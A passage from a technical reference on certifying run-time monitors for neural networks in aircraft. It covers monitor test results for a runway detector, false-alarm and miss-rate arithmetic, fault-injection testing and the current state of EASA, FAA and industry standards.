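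Counting images also leaves out what happens to the aircraft. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then counting the dangerous events it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. In one study of emergency drone landings, researchers scored the safety of every possible landing zone and used the scores to compare the system with and without its monitors.

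A monitor also misses a fault if its alarm comes too late. *Applying Sensor Integrity Concepts to Detect Intermittent Bugs in Aviation Software* (Rife, Huang and Guyer, 2019) sets a limit on the time between a fault becoming dangerous and the fallback taking over. In aviation, this limit can be as short as two seconds.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to the runway detector discussed earlier. The training images were synthetic, made with Google Earth Studio. The team discarded the 36 per cent that were outside the approach cone and divided the rest by runway, using 22 runways for training and 5 for validation.

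The network was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. The team tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place.

Each image had to pass three monitors described earlier, in this order: the domain check on the approach cone, the image check on brightness and similar properties, and, after the network had run, the box monitor on the network's internal values. The table gives the results per 1,000 test images, with the last column calculated from the others.

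| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Box | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| Domain and image | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
| Domain and box | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| Image and box | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

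Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the images that the network got right. As a result, the answers that reached the controller were only slightly more reliable than without the monitors. The monitors caught 97 errors per 1,000 images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 82.

The box monitor performed best, since the network had misjudged 38 per cent of the images that the monitor rejected. The figure was about 22 per cent for each of the other two, barely above the network's overall error rate. The domain check, however, is meant to reject images outside the domain even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

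They then degraded the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. This left the position data unchanged, so they tested only the image check and the box monitor. The results are again per 1,000 images.

| Degradation | Network errors | Missed by image check | Missed by box monitor | Missed by both | Good images rejected by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 281 | 43 | 215 | 33 | 589 |
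| Brightness, medium | 451 | 5 | 323 | 5 | 539 |
| Brightness, large | 605 | 0 | 401 | 0 | 395 |
| Defocus blur, small | 246 | 173 | 192 | 141 | 317 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 421 | 0 | 327 | 0 | 579 |
| Defocus blur, large | 616 | 0 | 486 | 0 | 384 |
| Fog, small | 242 | 153 | 192 | 126 | 351 |
| Fog, medium | 261 | 62 | 204 | 50 | 602 |
| Fog, large | 293 | 12 | 213 | 9 | 672 |
| Frosted blur, small | 272 | 220 | 223 | 184 | 218 |
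| Frosted blur, medium | 386 | 327 | 326 | 275 | 214 |
| Frosted blur, large | 407 | 124 | 324 | 101 | 460 |
| Noise, small | 319 | 0 | 280 | 0 | 679 |
| Noise, medium | 600 | 0 | 563 | 0 | 400 |
| Noise, large | 816 | 0 | 769 | 0 | 184 |

In the six rows where the image check has a zero, it rejected practically every image, so the zeros are not evidence that it can recognise errors. With medium frosted blur, it rejected 16 per cent of the images the network got wrong and 22 per cent of those it got right.

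Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such degradation is rare. The rate for fog is easier to defend, because the network's stated domain excludes fog and a monitor should reject it.

The box monitor did worst in heavy noise, where it also rejected 46 per cent of the correct detections. Most of the errors there were probably runways that the network missed, and the monitor cannot detect that kind of error.

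### From rejected images to false alarms

The designer has to convert a rejection rate into alarms per flight to judge it. Four independent checks that each reject 1 per cent of good images will together reject 3.9 per cent of them. At 10 images a second, that is about 24 false alarms a minute.

A common remedy is to act only after three rejections in a row. If successive images were independent, the chance of rejecting any particular three would be 0.039³, or about 6 in 100,000, which would produce a false alarm roughly every 28 minutes. The rule also delays a justified alarm by 0.2 seconds, leaving less time for the recovery.

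However, consecutive images are nearly identical, so they are not independent. Suppose that after rejecting one good image, the monitor rejects the next one nine times out of ten. The overall rate is still 3.9 per cent, but the rejections now come in bursts that last a second on average. There are about 2.4 bursts a minute, and four in five include at least three images, so the rule leaves 1.9 alarms a minute. An approach from 3 nautical miles at 70 metres per second takes about 80 seconds, so this monitor would interrupt most landings.

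Waiting for five seconds of continuous rejection would reduce the false alarms to about one every 74 minutes. But in those five seconds, the aircraft in the previous section's runway example would drift more than 5 metres sideways.

A longer confirmation time can also prevent the monitor from detecting a failure at all. Hübener, Luckner and Weber (2024), in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, added confirmation times to several checks that operated only in the normal flight envelope. Most of the simulated failures took the aircraft out of that envelope before the confirmation time had passed, which switched the checks off.

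### Choosing a threshold and a confirmation time

SAE International, the aerospace standards organisation, published the guide ARP6539, *Validation and Verification Process Steps for Monitors Development in Complex Flight Control*, in 2017 and reaffirmed it in 2022. According to Torens and colleagues, the guide centres on a monitor performance analysis, which also helps engineers choose settings that resist nuisance alarms.

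*Monitor Performance Analysis* (2017), a patent document, describes a method in which the designer identifies a hazard boundary, beyond which the monitor must trigger, and a nuisance boundary, within which it must not. In this method, confirmation time must likewise lie between a nuisance limit and a protection limit.

Suppose ordinary gusts push an aircraft past the threshold for up to 0.5 seconds, and the fallback can still succeed if the monitor triggers within 1.2 seconds. A confirmation time of 0.8 seconds satisfies both limits. If a wet runway lengthens the recovery so much that the monitor must trigger within 0.4 seconds, no confirmation time satisfies both. The designer then has to change the system or its requirements, or formally accept the deviation.

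The size of error that a monitor can detect also limits the choice of threshold. Rife and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which a fault shifts the average of a measurement but not its spread. Suppose a monitor compares the network's estimate of sideways position with an independent source. When the network is working, the difference follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The table covers errors to one side only.

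| Threshold | False alarms per check | Smallest error missed no more than once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.3% | 6.3 m |
| 3 m | 0.13% | 7.3 m |
| 4.3 m | 0.001% | 8.5 m |

The rest of the system must tolerate any error smaller than the one in the last column. With the highest threshold, the smallest reliably detectable error is larger than the 8-metre safety limit in the runway example. Even that threshold would give a false alarm about every three hours if the monitor made ten independent checks a second. A more accurate position source would help with both problems. Halving the standard deviation would halve every distance in the table without changing the false-alarm rates.

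These figures depend on the extreme ends of the normal distribution, where real data often differ from it. Rife and colleagues acknowledge that their model is approximate. Navigation engineers use a wider distribution that they expect to cover the real errors.

### How rarely the monitor may miss

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flight hours. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give the target for a safety-critical function such as flight control as no more than one failure in a billion hours. If every missed error leads to a failure, the permitted miss rate is:

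(1 in 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 in 10,000) = 1 in 100,000

Rife and colleagues divide the risk the same way in their analysis of conventional autopilot software, although they do not yet specify a unit of time for the figures. They also assume that the fallback never fails.

This target corresponds to a detection rate of 99.999 per cent, and the prototype built by Rife and colleagues fell far short of it. They tested it in simulated flights on three real bugs in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. It raised the alarm in 55, 65 and 99 per cent of the samples taken while the bugs were active, and in about 20 per cent of normal samples. Rife and colleagues deliberately used the simplest methods and expect to improve on these results.

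To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1 in 100,000 dangerous errors, testers must run it on about 300,000 independent dangerous errors without a miss. If the true miss rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of catching all *n* errors would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about that number. If the monitor misses one error, the requirement rises to about 474,000.

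If a dangerous error occurred once every 10,000 flight hours, collecting 300,000 of them in service would take 3 billion hours. Developers therefore have to create errors artificially, but even a large number of these may provide little independent evidence. Dario and colleagues tested 33,180 images, made by degrading 2,212 originals that showed 79 runways. If a monitor's success depended entirely on the runway, the test would amount to 79 independent cases. Even with no misses, 79 cases would show only that the miss rate was below about 4 per cent.

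The artificial errors must also have the same causes as real ones, especially causes that affect the monitor too. In heavy noise, Dario and colleagues' box monitor missed 94 per cent of the errors. If such noise caused 1 in 100,000 of a network's dangerous errors, those misses alone would use up nearly the whole allowance. A test without noise would not reveal these misses.

Mathematical methods only partly remove the need for samples. Levy and Perl report that exact proofs become impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. They propose RoMA, a statistical tool that estimates how often small random changes to an input cause an error. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1 per cent of the true probabilities. Levy and Perl warn that any statistical result depends on how the samples were chosen, and that RoMA assumes a normal distribution,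 which does not fit every kind of data.

### Reducing the evidence needed

Changes to the system can make the target easier to demonstrate. Except where noted, the table is still based on an assumed rate of one dangerous error in 10,000 hours.

| Design | Permitted miss rate | Errors to test without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, catastrophic effect | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Two independent monitors | About 1 in 320 each | 950 for each |
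| Network errs once in a million hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Failure permitted once in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 29 |

Using two monitors seems to save the most effort without changing the network or its role, but the calculation works only if they miss errors independently. If the second monitor misses one in ten of the errors that get past the first, instead of one in 320, the combined miss rate is 32 times too high. Demonstrating the combined rate directly would again take 300,000 errors. Two monitors together also raise more false alarms than either would alone.

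Different kinds of monitor can still cover each other's weaknesses. On Dario and colleagues' noisy images, the image check rejected almost everything the box monitor let through. The evidence for combining them is stronger here than on ordinary images, where the gain over random rejection was small.

If developers improve the network so that the monitor has fewer errors to catch, some of the safety evidence has to come from the network instead of the monitor. They would need about 3 million representative hours without a dangerous error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the network makes one at most once in a million hours.

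A simple check can avoid part of the statistical problem because engineers can prove that its logic is correct. They still need evidence about the measurements and the fallback's response time, but can often get it from established tests of sensors and actuators.

Giving the network a less critical role reduces the number of test errors needed the most. If it only advises a pilot who can see the runway, a missed error may have a major effect instead of a catastrophic one. Hübener and colleagues use a limit of one major failure per 100,000 flight hours, which would reduce the number needed from 300,000 to 29. The designer must then show that the pilot would notice the error in time.

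### Testing with injected faults

Engineers test monitors by deliberately introducing faults. The most detailed recent example comes from a project that the Technical University of Berlin and Liebherr-Aerospace, a maker of flight-control equipment, carried out for EASA. The project covered conventional control software, but its methods would also suit a monitor that checks a neural network's commands or the aircraft's response.

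Liebherr-Aerospace's *Flight control laws and air data monitors* (2024) describes 24 monitoring functions tested on a simulated regional jet. Some compared the software's commands with those of a simpler control mode. Others checked limits, or whether the aircraft responded sensibly to the pilot.

Hübener and colleagues created failures by replacing a command with a false signal or by changing the software itself, for example by reversing a sign. They used only failures that would be catastrophic and combined them with different flight conditions and manoeuvres, which gave 857 tests. They report how often at least one of the 24 functions detected each failure.

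| Injected failure | Tests in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Elevator or rudder command runs away | 100% |
| Aileron command freezes | 80% |
| Stall protection activates by mistake | 75% |
| Overspeed protection activates by mistake | 67% |
| Pitch protection activates by mistake | 37.5% |

The last failure made the aircraft ignore the pilot's pitch commands but keep flying steadily, so the aircraft did not exceed any limits. A check for missing responses should have caught this, but it required a large control stick movement, which the simulated pilot never made. The result therefore depended on the pilot model as well as the monitor. A neural network that stopped responding in steady flight could be just as hard to detect.

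Liebherr-Aerospace concludes that the monitor can effectively detect all the failures, which overstates the results in the last two rows. The project aimed for 100 per cent detection but accepted 75 per cent, assuming that better settings would make up the difference. Even 857 detections in 857 independent tests would show only that the miss rate was below about 1 in 290.

Where possible, the tests should include failures that are only just dangerous, because a monitor that catches a violent failure may still miss a mild one. In *Validation Activities for Flight Control Law Monitors*, Hübener, Arnold and colleagues limited the size and speed of their false commands so that the aircraft barely crossed a hazard threshold.

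The EASA project also ran 1,348 tests without failures to look for false alarms. These included turbulence, abrupt manoeuvres and gusts strong enough to occur only once in 70,000 flight hours. Hübener and colleagues weighted the results by how often each condition occurs and accepted up to one false alarm in 100,000 hours. The next table shows how this works for the check on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

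| Condition | How often it occurs | Tests with a false alarm | False alarms per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Every hour | 0% | 0 |
| Moderate gust | Once in 1,000 hours | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| Abrupt manoeuvre | Once in 27,000 hours | 5.9% | 2.2 |
| Severe gust | Once in 70,000 hours | 21.6% | 3.1 |
| Total | | | 9.3 |

The check just meets the limit of 10 false alarms per million hours. A check on the direction of aileron commands would add about 6 more, so the two together could exceed the limit even though each meets it alone. A third check, on the direction of pitch movement, gave false alarms in 15.5 per cent of the tests in normal operation and would be unusable without changes.

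When Liebherr-Aerospace ranked the monitoring functions, resistance to false alarms counted for 60 per cent of the score, detection for 30 per cent and ease of implementation for 10 per cent. Resistance to false alarms counted most because present control systems very rarely fail, so a monitor that often disconnects them could make flying less safe. A neural network with a higher error rate might justify giving detection more weight.

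The project assumed that all sensor data were correct and that the backup control mode had no errors. A monitor for a vision network would also need tests with bad data. Developers can degrade the images, as Dario and colleagues did, or use a deliberately defective network, as Cofer's team did for taxiing.

Recorded flights are most useful for measuring false alarms. Developers can install a monitor that records when it would have triggered but cannot intervene. Showing that the rate is below one false alarm in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a false alarm. A fleet of 100 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could log that in one year. The same flights would contain only about 30 dangerous errors if the network made one every 10,000 hours.

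### Thresholds tuned on the test data

Test results can also look too good when engineers test a monitor on the same data they used to choose its settings. Suppose a test set contains 50 network errors and an engineer lowers the threshold until the monitor catches all of them. The measured miss rate is zero, but a new error from the same source has a 1 in 51 chance of looking less suspicious than any of the 50, and the monitor may then miss it. The miss rate could therefore be about 2 per cent, roughly 2,000 times the rate allowed above.

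Liebherr-Aerospace warns that engineers could reach the required false-alarm percentage just by changing the test conditions. Developers should therefore choose the monitor's settings on one set of data, fix them, and measure the result on another. The second set should contain different runways, weather and faults, not just different images of the same flights.

A monitor may not be prepared for unforeseen problems. Dang and colleagues note that the few studies of threshold selection usually assume flight data will resemble the training data, even though monitors are partly meant to handle data that do not. They investigated whether adding generic disturbances when choosing the threshold makes a monitor more robust to unforeseen ones.

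A change of runway alone can make a monitor reject many more images. For their image check, Dario and colleagues give the example of excluding 1 per cent of the training images for each of the four properties, which would reject at most 4 per cent of those images. On the new runways, the check rejected 19 per cent of the ordinary test images. It also rejected 18 per cent of the images that had passed the domain check, so images outside the approach cone do not explain the increase.

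## Justifying the monitor to a certifying authority

To get a monitor approved, the applicant needs an assurance argument as well as good test results. The argument explains step by step why the evidence, including those results, shows that the aircraft is safe. The applicant, usually the manufacturer of the aircraft or its equipment, submits it to the authority, whose specialists look for steps that do not follow.

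### Five claims and their evidence

An argument for a monitored neural network has to establish five claims.

| Claim | Typical evidence | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | Hazard assessments, accident records, independent review | Nobody can prove that nothing is missing |
| The monitor detects each hazard in time | Injected faults, timing analysis, proofs of the monitor's logic | Rare errors, and errors that look normal |
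| The fallback is safe | Simulation and flight tests from many starting states | Tests that start from calm, well-controlled flight |
| The monitor and fallback meet the required assurance level | Requirements, reviews, tests and coverage records | Monitors that are themselves learned |
| The network cannot defeat the monitor or fallback | Analysis of shared hardware, software, data and power | Common sensors and assumptions |

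Completeness is the hardest claim to support because no test measures it. Two teams can give a rough estimate by listing hazards separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second team found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70 per cent. If it also found 70 per cent of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 47, so about three are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, which is likely when they have similar training.

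The list must include hazards that the monitor creates. For example, a monitor that stops a taxiing aircraft whenever the network looks unreliable protects the aircraft from leaving the pavement, but may stop it on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

To show that the monitor detects hazards in time, the applicant should link each hazard to a specific check and to that check's longest possible delay, not its average. A monitor that usually responds in half a second but takes three seconds when the processor is busy does not meet a two-second limit.

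Evidence for the fallback often comes from conditions that are too easy. A go-around that works a thousand times from a stable approach may still fail when it begins in a crosswind with the aircraft banked 15 degrees. The monitor is most likely to trigger in conditions like these, so tests of the fallback should start from the states in which the network would hand over control.

The development claim is easiest to support when the monitor is conventional software. Suppose a requirement reads, "If the position data is valid and the aircraft is more than 4.3 metres from the centreline, select the fallback." Full condition coverage includes a test with invalid data, which reveals that the rule leaves the network in control when the aircraft's position is unknown. In the first section, the same kind of coverage provided almost no information about the trained weights.

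A network can accidentally prevent a monitor from working. Suppose both run on one processor in a cycle of 100 milliseconds, and the monitor needs 10. If the network's calculation overruns to 95 milliseconds, the monitor cannot finish in time. Engineers prevent this by giving each program its own memory and a fixed time slot. The network can also command a bank so steep that the fallback can no longer recover the aircraft. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command the network could send before the next check.

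### Dividing the permitted risk

A weakness in one claim uses up risk that the others could have had. For a catastrophic hazard, a simple estimate is:

accident rate ≈ *e*(*m* + *f*) + *af* + *u*

Here *e* is the number of dangerous network errors per flight hour, *m* is the share of those errors that the monitor misses or detects too late, and *f* is the chance that the fallback fails when it takes over. *a* is the number of false alarms per hour, and *u* is the accident rate from hazards that nobody listed.

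Suppose the limit is one accident in a billion hours and the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. The applicant might divide the limit as follows.

| Source of risk | Assumption | Accidents per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or late detections | 5 in a million errors | 0.50 |
| Fallback fails after a justified alarm | 2 in a million uses | 0.20 |
| Fallback fails after a false alarm | One false alarm in 100,000 hours | 0.02 |
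| Hazards nobody listed | Unknown | At most 0.28 |

If false alarms came every 10 hours instead, the rate in the third row would rise to 200 accidents per billion hours. A monitor that triggers too often can therefore invalidate the safety argument even when it misses nothing.

The fallback's share is also hard to demonstrate by testing alone. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than twice in a million uses takes about 1.5 million independent trials without a failure. Applicants therefore need to analyse the aircraft's motion as well as run tests. The estimate leaves out mistakes in the monitor's own code because the aviation industry controls those through rigorous development rather than assigning them a failure rate.

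### Using standards that already exist

An applicant can structure much of this argument around F3269-21, which requires trusted components around the network, a stated region of coverage, and an account of every delay until recovery is complete. It deals more directly with in-flight monitoring than the other documents described here, but it does not supply thresholds or prove that a particular monitor works.

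A standard published by ASTM is also not automatically acceptable to an authority. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports, for example, that the FAA accepted another ASTM standard, F3264-25, as a means of complying with 65 sections of Part 23, its rules for smaller aeroplanes. Manufacturers do not have to use that standard and may propose another method for the FAA to accept. It is unclear whether F3269-21 has similar general acceptance, so an applicant should agree on its use with the authority before designing around it.

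DO-178C covers the monitor's software, DO-254 its electronic hardware and ARP4754A the development of the whole system, while ARP4761 describes the safety assessment. Applying these established documents to a monitor that compares a position with a boundary requires no special theory of machine learning. For such a monitor, compliance with them is the most mature part of the argument.

A learned monitor, such as an autoencoder, needs the same kind of justification as the network it checks, and these documents do not solve that problem.

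### The unfinished standard for machine learning

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* presents the committee's analysis of why existing standards cannot reliably cover AI. The committee's planned document, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning.

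The standard has been close to completion for some time. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. In August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told a technical meeting that they aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's committee web page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the final standard has been published, and applicants should treat it as a draft until one of the two bodies issues it.

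ED-324 concerns the learned part of the system more than the conventional monitor around it, so its likely value to the argument is in limiting *e*, the rate of dangerous errors, and in supporting any monitor that is itself learned. Fateh Kaakai, whose proposal for monitoring over three time periods appears earlier in this reference, is one of the committee's chairs, but the standard will not necessarily require his method.

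### EASA's proposals

Europe is writing rules as well as standards. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety.

EASA's proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA had not published that proposal by September either, so applicants do not yet have a finished European rule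 for certifying a monitored network in flight control.

A separate document, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI concept paper, addresses the more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) released it in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, the method behind many networks that compute commands, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The version of the runway alignment system without human supervision belongs in this second category, so it is outside the scope of the 2025 proposal.

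EASA's concept papers show what the agency may want but are not binding. EASA described Issue 02, from 2024, as a set of usable objectives and not definitive guidance, although the agency can refer to it in the requirements for an individual project. Issue 02 treats "learning assurance" and "AI safety risk mitigation" as separate subjects, which suggests that an applicant could not use a monitor to replace all evidence about training.

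Werner and colleagues identify a practical difficulty with this approach. EASA sets objectives for things like a network's operating domain, but no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for achieving them. An applicant who knows that the monitor must respect the domain may still have to persuade the agency that a particular fog detector is good enough.

EASA (2026) briefly described its expectations to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. The agency wants evidence, including performance monitoring, that an AI system works safely within its declared domain. It also suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect data drift, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

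This kind of monitoring covers a whole fleet over months, while a run-time monitor has seconds to protect one aircraft, but the run-time monitor's records can help with both tasks. Suppose a fleet flies 300,000 hours a year and its monitors normally raise three false alarms in that time. If they raise twelve in a year, chance is a poor explanation, because at the old rate that would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The camera, the surroundings or the network's performance has probably changed.

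CAPA reports that EASA planned to support the certification of an AI traffic-detection system with continuous safety assessment in service. Such assessment can reveal problems that tests missed, but it comes too late to replace the evidence a flight-control monitor needs before its first passenger flight.

### Three overarching properties

The FAA's roadmap sets principles and priorities for introducing AI safely into aircraft. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, so following it would not by itself get a monitor certified. It favours existing standards where they fit, which helps an applicant whose monitor and fallback are conventional.

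For the parts that do not fit, the FAA and NASA are considering the overarching properties as a basis for another means of compliance. An applicant would show that a product has these three properties.

| Property | What the applicant must show | Example for a runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is a correct and complete account of what people need | The requirements cover every estimate the controller uses |
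| Correctness | The product behaves as defined in all foreseeable conditions | The estimates are accurate enough by day and night |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect | No unplanned feature of the network can steer the aircraft off the runway |

Innocuity is hard to show for a network. The unwanted third neuron in the made-up example in the first section would violate it, and nobody can trace each neuron of a large network to a requirement.

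Paul and colleagues tried to adapt the properties to neural networks in their July 2026 study for the FAA. They had previously applied the approach to a system at DAL D, where a failure has only minor effects. The runway alignment system, at DAL A, was a harder test. The study does not state FAA policy.

The argument has a main claim for each property and a set of premises, each of which needs its own evidence. The intent argument covers the requirements and the development data, which must suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect examples.

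The correctness argument covers training, the finished network and its implementation on the aircraft's computer. Developers build and test the network with one dataset and qualify it with a logically independent one, for the same reason that they should test a monitor on data they did not use to tune it. They run the network on the qualification data after training and again on the target computer or a suitable substitute, because converting a network to run on different hardware can change its output.

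For innocuity, Paul and colleagues replace the search for unnecessary parts with a search for harmful behaviour:

1. List every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect.
2. Include wrong answers to ordinary inputs, even though developers expect any trained network to give some.
3. Write a requirement that mitigates each item, either on the component itself or on the system that receives its output.
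4. Conclude that no part of the component can cause an unacceptable effect.

This conclusion follows only if the hazard list is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for real-world systems. Their method therefore moves the problem from the network's structure to the hazard list, where engineers can at least discuss it in terms of what the aircraft does.

### What monitoring contributes to the three properties

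This argument uses monitoring on both the network's inputs and its outputs. The component includes a filter that checks the inputs, and the flight management system has to catch any wrong answers the component still produces.

The innocuity argument requires only that suitable downstream requirements exist. The applicant shows separately, under conventional standards, that the flight management system meets them. Paul and colleagues call this combination hybrid certification. The division of work is sensible, but an applicant could complete the innocuity argument before testing the monitor.

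The approach also assumes that other engineers have verified the software that prepares the camera images. Every image must go through the same preparation in development, qualification and flight, since a change in cropping or brightness could invalidate the earlier results. All three properties must also rest on the same assumptions, so an applicant could not argue correctness for daylight alone but innocuity for both day and night.

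The study's example requirements show how easily gaps arise. The network estimates both the aircraft's angle and its sideways distance, but the requirements cover only the angle, so a network could meet them while misplacing the centreline. The requirements are illustrations, not a full specification, but a certifying authority would have to reject such a gap under intent.

The downstream requirement, which calls for an announcement when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles, also has a gap. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, and one network correctly estimates a distance of 0 metres while the other two both estimate 15 metres. Two of the estimates agree, so on a literal reading the system makes no announcement, and a majority vote would choose the wrong answer. The example requirements also don't specify what should happen when all three filters block their images, although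 that loss would be catastrophic.

Better requirements can repair these gaps, but the study also leaves more fundamental questions open. Paul and colleagues ask how to define an abnormal input when the possible inputs are complex, how to assign a failure probability to a trained model, and how to detect its failures reliably at run time. The last two questions correspond to *e* and *m* in the estimate above, so the overarching properties organise the argument but do not yet supply its most important numbers.

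There is more experience with conventional software. Paul and colleagues cite a 2021 exercise in which Graydon and Cronin showed, after the fact, that geofencing software had the three properties. This makes the method more credible for a simple position monitor than for the network the monitor protects. Paul and colleagues also cite Späth and colleagues, who applied the properties to three machine-learning systems and listed "defeaters", or specific reasons to doubt a claim. An applicant could do the same for a monitor, for example by asking what would make every independent position source wrong at once.

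The FAA's other report from the summer of 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, is broader. It assesses assurance techniques for AI, including RTA and contingency management, which means deciding what an aircraft should do after something goes wrong. It treats both as ways to reduce risk and recommends new AI-specific standards, new certification processes and more research into real-time monitoring.

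The report therefore supports using run-time assurance (RTA), but not the view that RTA already solves the certification problem. Its work ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so its recommendations may miss some recent progress. But the July study still lists run-time detection as an open question.

### A filtered controller under military rules

Military aircraft are certified differently. Rowanhill and colleagues examined how a neural controller with a command filter might comply with MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria. Their filter used active set invariance, described earlier.

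Rowanhill and colleagues consider a neural controller difficult or impossible to certify directly under the handbook's criteria, because it is complex and may continue to learn. The handbook's writers had not anticipated this type of filter, so the applicant cannot point to a criterion written for it.

The proposed solution is to explain how the filter achieves the purpose of the existing criteria by keeping the aircraft in the safe set whatever the network commands. This reasoning works well for criteria about the aircraft's behaviour, since the filter determines which commands reach the controls. It does not work for criteria that depend on understanding the controller's internal design, because the argument deliberately leaves the network unexplained.

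The applicant also has to defend the figures that the filter's guarantee depends on. If the filter allows for gusts of up to 10 metres per second, the applicant must justify that limit and explain what happens in a gust of 15.

Rowanhill and colleagues argued for compliance, but their analysis is not an official finding that an aircraft met any criterion. It does show that an applicant can sometimes use an existing standard instead of waiting for a new one, if the authority accepts an unfamiliar way of meeting it. They also suggest using such arguments to update the criteria.

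### How much assurance a monitor can replace

These routes do not settle a major disagreement over how much assurance the network itself needs. Some engineers think a trusted monitor should allow a much less assured network to fly. Others want the network to have substantial learning assurance too, meaning evidence about its data, training and performance.

The case for the monitor is that it moves the safety argument to components that engineers know how to verify. If a monitor and fallback keep an aircraft inside a geofence whatever the network commands, the network's training has little bearing on whether the aircraft crosses the boundary. Developers can also improve the network without repeating the whole safety argument. The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance provides practical evidence for this approach.

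EASA accepts that an AI tool used by aviation organisations might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This principle is not a rule for airborne networks, but the reasoning is similar. A geofence monitor can fully verify a network's output, but a monitor of camera-based estimates cannot.

Opponents therefore object that monitors miss errors. In the estimate above, the number of missed errors depends on how often the network makes them. If an unassured network makes a dangerous error every hundred hours, the monitor must miss no more than 1 in 10 million of those errors, even if everything else works perfectly. If nobody has studied the network carefully, its error rate is unknown, and so is how reliably the monitor must catch errors.

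Another objection is that monitors can reduce availability. Dario and colleagues' three monitors rejected so many correct answers that an aircraft relying on them would depend on its fallback for much of the approach. Where losing guidance is catastrophic, as in the runway alignment system, each unnecessary rejection also raises the risk of an accident. Unlike a better fallback, better training data can reduce both the errors and the unfamiliar images that cause alarms.

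ECA, the European pilots' association, objects for a different reason. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers "black box" systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or trace their decisions. In ECA's view, calling a system AI does not justify less control or understanding. A monitor would not meet this objection, because stopping an unsafe command does not explain why the network produced it. ECA's standard may be too strict when a simple filter can make every possible command from the network safe, but it is reasonable when the crew must decide whether to trust the network's estimate.

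Current practice lies between the two positions. Under the rules that Fenn and colleagues describe, a suitable monitor could lower a network from DAL A to DAL C, but not remove its assurance requirements. Paul and colleagues likewise require evidence about the network's data and training as well as downstream protection. EASA wants the effort to match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. This would give credit for a good monitor, but it does not specify how much.

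The evidence supports giving more credit to monitors of commands than to monitors of perception. For a network that flies inside a geofence, the applicant can base most of the safety argument on an independent position source and a proven fallback, with learning assurance mainly keeping alarms rare. The applicant also needs strong evidence about the network itself if it locates the runway. No published rule yet specifies how much evidence is enough for the monitor or the network, so applicants have to settle that with the authority for each project.
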